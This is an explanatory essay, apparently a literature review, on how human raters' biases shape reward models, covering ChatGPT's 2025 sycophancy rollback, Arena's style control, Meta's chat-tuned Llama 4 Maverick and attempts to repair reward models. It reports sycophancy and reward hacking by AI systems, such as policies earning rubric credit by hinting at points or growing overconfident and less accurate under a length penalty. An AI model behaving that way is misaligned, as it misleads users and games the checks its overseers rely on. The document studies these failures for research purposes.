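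In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler asked what tests for sycophancy would have found if OpenAI had run them. Anyone with access to a chatbot can run such tests, but only its developer can remove one reward signal, repeat the training and see whether the sycophancy goes away. OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment in its two accounts, where it calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams inside the company identified the "culprit" as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

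The rollback is a poor test of that explanation because it reversed all the changes at once, and the version it restored, from late March, was apparently sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. If OpenAI first used the thumbs signal in April, something else must have caused the earlier sycophancy. However, OpenAI said in its first account that it uses thumbs ratings to shape its models' behaviour, without saying when it started, so the March version may have learned from them in some other way.

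### A user's approval and a paid rater's judgement

Developers usually screen paid raters and give them written instructions. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up has no such instructions and may mean only that the answer was pleasant to read. Users who click may also differ from those who don't.

Thumbs ratings are also harder to interpret statistically because each one rates a single answer. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, anything that makes both equally more appealing cancels out, like the constant c(x) in the Bradley–Terry model. Without that comparison or other information about the user, a developer can't tell whether a thumbs-up came from a cheerful user who likes most answers or a demanding user who received an excellent one.

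Users do have the advantage of knowing what they wanted. Someone who asks how to fix a printer can tell whether the advice worked, which a contractor reading the question can't. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and for a question like this it probably does. The advantage largely disappears when someone asks whether their business idea is good, because they won't find out for months and may badly want a particular answer. Since people tend to trust sycophantic models more, developers can't rely on users to notice sycophancy.

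OpenAI planned to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people enjoy flattery at first but tire of it within a week, which may explain why the model did well in the A/B test but drew complaints from the public. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. OpenAI already tracked how often people returned, and the flattering version did better on that measure too.

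Frequent use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely or distressed may have used ChatGPT more, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. Even so, rewarding return visits could train a policy to do whatever keeps such people talking.

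In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. For at least some users, approval fell as quality rose, so a reward model that accurately predicted their approval would have favoured GPT-4o's more validating behaviour.

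Newer chatbots can still be sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic describes these two subjects as exceptions. A user's claims are hard to check in both. The percentages measure the finished chatbot's behaviour, so they can't show whether its reward model, its base model or something else in its training was responsible. Deciding what counts as sycophantic in a conversation about faith also takes judgement.

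### Separating style from strength on the Arena

Arena votes also come from users, but they are public, so outsiders can study them. The site's leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each language model a single score based on how often it wins. A model's score therefore includes any advantage it gets from writing longer or more heavily formatted answers.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started the Arena, introduced a correction called style control. It adds style to the formula:

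P(model i beats model j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ · z)

where βᵢ and βⱼ are the two models' strengths, z lists the differences in style between their answers, and γ gives the weight of each difference. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(length of i's answer − length of j's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference as a fraction of the total. An extra 20 tokens counts for 0.33 before rescaling if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style can explain.

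Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling sets one unit to one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from their appearing in longer answers.

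These formatting effects look much smaller than the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for structured answers in Arena data, even though both analyses held length fixed. One likely reason is that style control also accounts for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models use more headings, their wins count towards their strength rather than the headings. The two analyses also measured formatting differently and used different data, so the gap between them isn't a precise estimate of the effect of accounting for the model.

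The correction changed some models' ranks substantially. The table gives their ranks before and after LMSYS controlled for both length and formatting, on all prompts and on a subset of hard ones.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
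| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Ranks may exaggerate the changes, because several models shared sixth place, and where scores are that close, a small adjustment can move a model past many others. The top model stayed in first place. Two small models fell the furthest, as would be expected if their style had been making up for weaker content.

However, style control can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. The regression can't separate the benefit of length itself from the benefit of the better content that comes with it. Length itself probably doesn't account for all of the benefit, since people usually rejected padding in the tests with edited answers.

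A later analysis by Arena, as the site is now called, added emojis and tone to the controls, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. The negative answers probably won because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. A rude answer to that request does what the user wanted, so a reward model that learned to prefer it would be learning the task.

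### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Developers have strong reasons to care about these votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people were using the scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement (reproduced by Willison) gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. The version the public could download was different.

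LMArena, as the site was then called, published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said it was testing several versions and had optimised this one for chat. Both sides agreed that Meta had adapted the model for conversation, so the dispute was mostly about disclosure.

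LMArena then added the public version. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post on X that put it in 32nd place. The post is weak evidence for the exact rank, but a large difference between the two versions would be informative. Because they are versions of one model, comparing them separates style from ability better than comparing GPT-4o-mini with Claude. Arena's analysis of tone also suggests that style helped the experimental version, which fell in the rankings once the regression controlled for style, emojis and sentiment.

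Even so, the case doesn't isolate the effect of a reward model. "Optimize for human preference" could mean reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on similar votes, or training the model to imitate sample answers chosen for their chatty style. The case also doesn't establish that the public version was just as good at the tasks, since the customised version may have followed users' requests better in some respects. The contests are still good evidence that a developer can win more approval from Arena voters by tuning a model for it, and that the gain partly reflects style.

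The voters' preference for style seems to have lasted. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 and finds the style weights fairly stable over time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, also controls for length and formatting, and adds a control for how long each answer takes to load.

In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary conversations in which it had replaced a single chatbot with two competing ones. This brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Favouring the left-hand answer is clearly an error, but favouring the same company's models may partly reflect quality,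 because LMArena had found in 2025 that Gemini models did better when continuing a conversation that another Gemini model had started.

Arena has also begun to measure things other than votes. In June 2026 it introduced a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks using software tools. The ranking is based on signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. Many of these are still forms of approval, though a user who downloads a file has at least found a use for it. Another signal is how often an agent's commands fail through its own mistakes. Arena's first rules for detecting these failures sometimes flagged correct tests and missed hidden errors, so it replaced them with an LLM judge in October 2026.

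## Attempts to remove rater bias from reward models

Arena's style control subtracts an estimated style effect from the votes, and developers have tried similar corrections on reward models. These corrections also test whether a reward model's score is a sound measure of quality plus a separate bonus for length or confidence. If it is, removing the bonus will leave the measure of quality intact. If the measure of quality itself depends partly on length as evidence, removing the effect of length will make it less accurate.

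Checking whether a repair has corrected rater error requires a standard other than approval, because the correction should bring the reward model's scores closer to the facts even where people choose differently. A repair that brings scores closer to people's choices has corrected the model's error in fitting those choices.

### Changing the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the four reward models they had tested on edited answers. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given fault, such as vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the fault, and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They then trained the models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

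| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, which people had mostly rejected. Results for structure got worse because people had strongly preferred structured answers, but the edited pairs always put the structure in the rejected answer, so training on them could only reduce the model's preference for it. For sycophancy, the models had already chosen the flattering version slightly less often than people did, and the training made them choose it even less often.

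The edited pairs also isolate vagueness poorly. The rejected answer was usually worse even before GPT-4o edited it, so a reward model can often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about vagueness. Pairing the original rejected answer with its vague version would work better. The experiment also measured success by agreement with people, so it could only detect a reduction in fitting error.

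Movva and colleagues changed existing labels instead. They reversed 1,000 Arena votes about refusals, which raised the reward model's safety score by 37 percentage points with little effect elsewhere. The voters' dislike of refusals therefore behaved much like a bonus that could be removed on its own. But the researchers had decided beforehand that refusing was correct, and the reward model learned their judgement in place of the voters'. Doing the same for scattered factual mistakes would be much harder, because someone would first have to find the votes that were wrong.

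### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* describes a repair that needs no retraining. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect h for many answers that have a feature and many that lack it, subtract one group's average from the other's, and scale the difference to length one. The result, p, is the direction in which the feature moves the network's activity. They then remove that direction:

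h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how much of the direction is present, and α sets how much of it to remove (α = 1 removes all of it). To remove several directions, the researchers make them perpendicular to one another, then subtract each in turn.

If the final step from h to the score is linear, so that r = w · h, the repair changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p). For example, if α = 1, p · h = 3 and w · p = 0.2, the answer loses 0.6 points. The method therefore subtracts a bonus whose size depends on the network's weights.

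The researchers used edited answers, like those in their tests, to find the directions for length and hedging. In both sets of pairs, the two answers are equally correct, which provides information that ordinary preference labels lack.

The hedging repair reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five reward models. On questions where a model had ranked the right answer first, it still scored the direct version higher after the repair. On the other questions, it now scored the hedged version higher. This is roughly what one would expect if the penalty had masked a usable ability to tell which answers were right.

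The length repair also helped, cutting the old DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair and did not change after the hedging repair. The researchers' formal test ruled out only a loss of five points or more, a loose margin, but the measured losses were much smaller.

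They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the results by model. (Fein and Lamparth were the joint first authors of *One Bias After Another*.) In length-adjusted comparisons, answers picked by the repaired model beat those picked by the original 51.5 to 54.4% of the time for four models, but only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because of DeBERTa. The newer models picked correct solutions about as often as before.

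Confidence ratings were harder to separate from quality. For three of the models, the table shows the correlation between the confidence rating a model preferred and whether it could identify the right answer.

| Reward model | No repair | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

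Completely removing the confidence directions doubled the correlation for the first model and cut it by more than half for the other two. In those two, the directions evidently carried real information about correctness along with any bias. A developer has to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

The method failed for sycophancy. The researchers couldn't reduce a reward model's agreement with wrong users without reducing its agreement with right ones or making the model worse in some other way. They conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as signals the model needs. The result doesn't rule out a more complicated repair, but it is evidence against the idea that sycophancy is a simple bonus added to an otherwise sound score.

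### When a longer answer is better

Other researchers have tried to separate length from quality during training. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, one trained to follow length and the other trained to be unrelated to it, and uses only the second for reinforcement learning. A simpler approach balances the training data so that the chosen answer is the longer one in only about half of the comparisons.

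Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. Lamparth and colleagues, who review the results, report that both weakened the link between score and length but made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices overall. On prompts where raters had wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Someone who asks for a full explanation of a contract has good reason to prefer a longer answer, so a reward model that ignores length loses useful information.

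The damage carried over to policies. Bu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy against each repaired reward model, then used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a policy trained against the unrepaired reward model.

| Repair | Wins | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced data | 25% | 45% |
| Two outputs, length discarded | 28% | 31% |
| Two outputs, length weighted by prompt | 37% | 28% |

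The last row is Bu and colleagues' method, which keeps the output for length and learns how much weight to give it on each prompt. The policy trained with this method wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the policy trained without a repair. With balanced data, the average fell to 125 tokens, below the policy's average of 198 before reinforcement learning.

These results come from single training runs without error bars, and the judge is a language model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was one of the features on which LLM judges differed most from people, so GPT-4o may have penalised the 125-token answers partly for being short. But GPT-4o's judgments can't explain the reward model's lower accuracy on its own preference data. The better result for prompt-dependent weights also makes sense if length is a fault in some answers but needed for the task in others.

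### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

A repair can hit its target and cause damage elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same Llama-based Skywork model that had reacted so strongly to hedging. They subtracted a penalty for length from its score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100

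The researchers trained the policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards an answer for scoring above other answers to the same prompt. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with four random seeds for each of three values of λ. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked them for the probability that each answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability.

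| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. With the strongest penalty, the policy also got far more TriviaQA questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Its stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65% (guessing would give 50%). None of these changes occurred without the penalty, so ordinary RLHF wasn't the cause.

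Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". On their account, once the policy could no longer increase its reward by writing longer responses, training pushed it towards other features that the reward model scored highly, including confidence. This is plausible for a reward model that penalises hedging, because cutting hedges also shortens the response and so reduces the length penalty.

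The numbers only partly fit that account. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only 4. A tendency to sound confident doesn't obviously explain why the policy would stop naming a novel's author correctly, so the strong penalty may have damaged its short answers in some other way.

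The researchers didn't test whether the reward model rewarded the trained policy's answers for confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions. The accuracy figure at λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, where answers were about as long as before training, the changes were at or near the limit of what could be detected with four seeds. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than they were before training, so the harm could be due to overcorrection as much as substitution.

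Other studies provide some support. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who tested the same kind of penalty on three other language models. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal, though the team didn't measure whether the penalty had increased it. Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the same Skywork reward model for other flaws, using edits that left length unchanged. The model gave higher scores to ten features that an LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. It therefore has flaws that a policy could exploit without making its responses longer.

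### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Researchers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, measuring whether its scores still correlate with answer length and whether it still ranks good answers first. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement of this kind can always distinguish a repair that removes a bias from one that moves or overcorrects it.

Their proof uses a simple model in which each answer has three features that follow bell curves. Call them length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the repair removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. In the answers that a policy writes before training, they may be correlated, and training then drags correlated features along together. For a drift penalty β, removing the reward for length changes the trained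 policy's average features by

change in confidence = −c / β

change in quality = −k / β

where c is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, and k is the correlation between length and quality. If longer answers tend to be better (k above zero), the reward for length had been raising quality by accident, and removing it lowers quality. The table shows four starting policies, with β = 1.

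| c | k | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence rises too |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moves to confidence |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the test set are the same in every row, so any score computed on the test set is also the same, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in it. Adding more questions about sycophancy or formatting doesn't help, because the outcome depends on answers outside the test set.

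In the paper's example, c is positive, so confidence falls in the middle two cases. This still counts as substitution because the definition covers any increase or decrease in an irrelevant feature. Reversing the sign, as in the table, gives a case that fits the name better, and the proof still holds. But the broad definition is a weakness, because a length repair that also reduced misplaced confidence would not count as a clean success.

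The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. Fixed tests have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise. This is a different team from the one that studied misleading answers. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n selection and 0.61 with their performance in PPO.

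*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how scores vary with length across many prompts and subtracts that curve. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones that best-of-n compares, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three models. The accuracy of the AllenAI model's choices on mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Huang and colleagues' own results were better, with policies trained on their corrected scores improving by about 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rates.

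### What would count as a successful repair

Lamparth and colleagues prove that researchers can tell the outcomes apart by looking at the trained policies. This requires optimising one policy against the original reward model and another against the repaired one, then comparing the two on true quality and on every irrelevant feature the researchers care about. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two different starting policies. They also recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy even when the repair targets only one of them.

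When a repair lowers quality, a useful check is to apply only part of the correction. If half the correction improves quality, the full version was too strong. If no amount helps, the feature probably carried information that the reward model needed.

None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed had all of this evidence. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Lamparth and colleagues' own tests showed this for two of the five, including the projection method from *One Bias After Another*. Another twelve improved the trained policy on some measure, but the researchers hadn't tracked enough other features to rule out substitution. The other thirteen had no clear measurement of how the repair itself affected policy quality.

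The evidence is incomplete, but two repairs appear to have improved the policies trained with them. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, trained a small extra network to absorb the effect of length and discarded it before reinforcement learning. In one comparison, human judges preferred the resulting policy's shorter answers about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used edited pairs, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but also trained a policy. Its length-adjusted win rate was 37%, against 19% for a policy trained without the repair. Some of the original reward models' bias toward length was apparently fitting error, since people were happy with shorter answers.

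Even with better tests, researchers can rule out the substitution of one bias for another only among the features they measure. When a task has no answer key, they usually measure quality with more human or LLM judgements, which may share the bias that the repair was supposed to remove.

### Modelling the raters' mistakes

Developers could try to learn how raters go wrong and infer what they would have chosen without those errors, instead of correcting the scores. Shah and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated agents with systematic biases, such as giving too little weight to distant rewards, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. The aim was to infer the agents' goals from their flawed behaviour.

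Behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so in one version the researchers gave the learner some tasks where the goal was already known, and in another they assumed that the agents were close to rational. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less well than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss in performance was larger than the gain from learning the bias. The agents were simulated and the tasks were small, so the result is at best modest encouragement for modelling contractors who compare essays.

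In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) extend the earlier work on raters who see only part of what happened. They show that developers may not need an exact description of what a rater believes if their model of the rater's beliefs is flexible enough to cover it. They suggest that such a model could be built from the internal representations of large language models, because these models have learned a lot about how people think. They call the proposal preliminary.

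These methods still use human approval, as evidence to be interpreted. They also depend on the researchers' judgement, because researchers choose the known cases or decide how rational to assume people are. A language model that represents raters' beliefs would also need checking against real raters. If it worked, it would model the raters themselves, which an ordinary reward model doesn't need to do.

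### Rewards checked by a program

For some tasks, developers can drop the reward model altogether. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a language model called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and similar problems, using rules that checked the final answer and its format. The company avoided a neural reward model at this stage because it had found that large-scale training could exploit one. R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

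When answer keys and tests determine the reward, a solution doesn't need a rater's approval, so a confident tone and a tidy layout don't increase the reward by themselves. People still choose the problems and write the answer keys and tests, but an error in an answer key is much easier to identify and fix than raters' general preference for fluent prose.

How much a check reduces the influence of rater approval depends on what it tests. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) used two easy tests that imitated hurried human checking, so the reward still reflected what a hurried rater would approve. A thorough set of tests would have rewarded something much closer to the task.

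Program checks also cover only some of what chatbots do. DeepSeek went back to reward models trained on preferences for general requests when it developed the final version of R1. Adding other aims to a checked reward can also cause familiar problems. Lamparth and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found that a constant length penalty during reasoning training led policies to cut their reasoning short and perform worse.

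### Rubrics graded by a language model

Rubrics make it possible to check answers to open-ended questions. For each prompt, someone writes a list of criteria, such as "advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days", and an LLM judge marks which ones an answer meets. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks. It therefore doesn't depend on a rater's overall impression, which Hosking and colleagues found could distort people's judgement of the facts. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote the criteria.

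Raters' approval can still influence rubric scores through the people who write the criteria and the model that grades answers against them. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, found problems with both when they trained a policy on rubric scores. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to meet more of them. Longer answers did not tend to meet more of the criteria for leaving something out. If each criterion is worth one point, an extra paragraph that covers two more required topics but adds one error still gains a point, so a policy can raise its score by writing more even though no one asked for longer answers.

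The grader was also too generous. Mahmoud and colleagues had a stronger panel of judges check the criteria that the grader had newly credited the policy with meeting. The panel rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. The policy had learned to earn credit by meeting half of a two-part criterion, hinting at a point without stating it, or mentioning roughly the right subject.

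Judges who hadn't seen the rubric rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. These results come from a single training run, and a stricter grader or more criteria about errors might have prevented some of the declines. Although the rubric replaced a rater's general impression with explicit standards, the policy still improved mainly on the listed criteria and whatever the grader could be led to accept.
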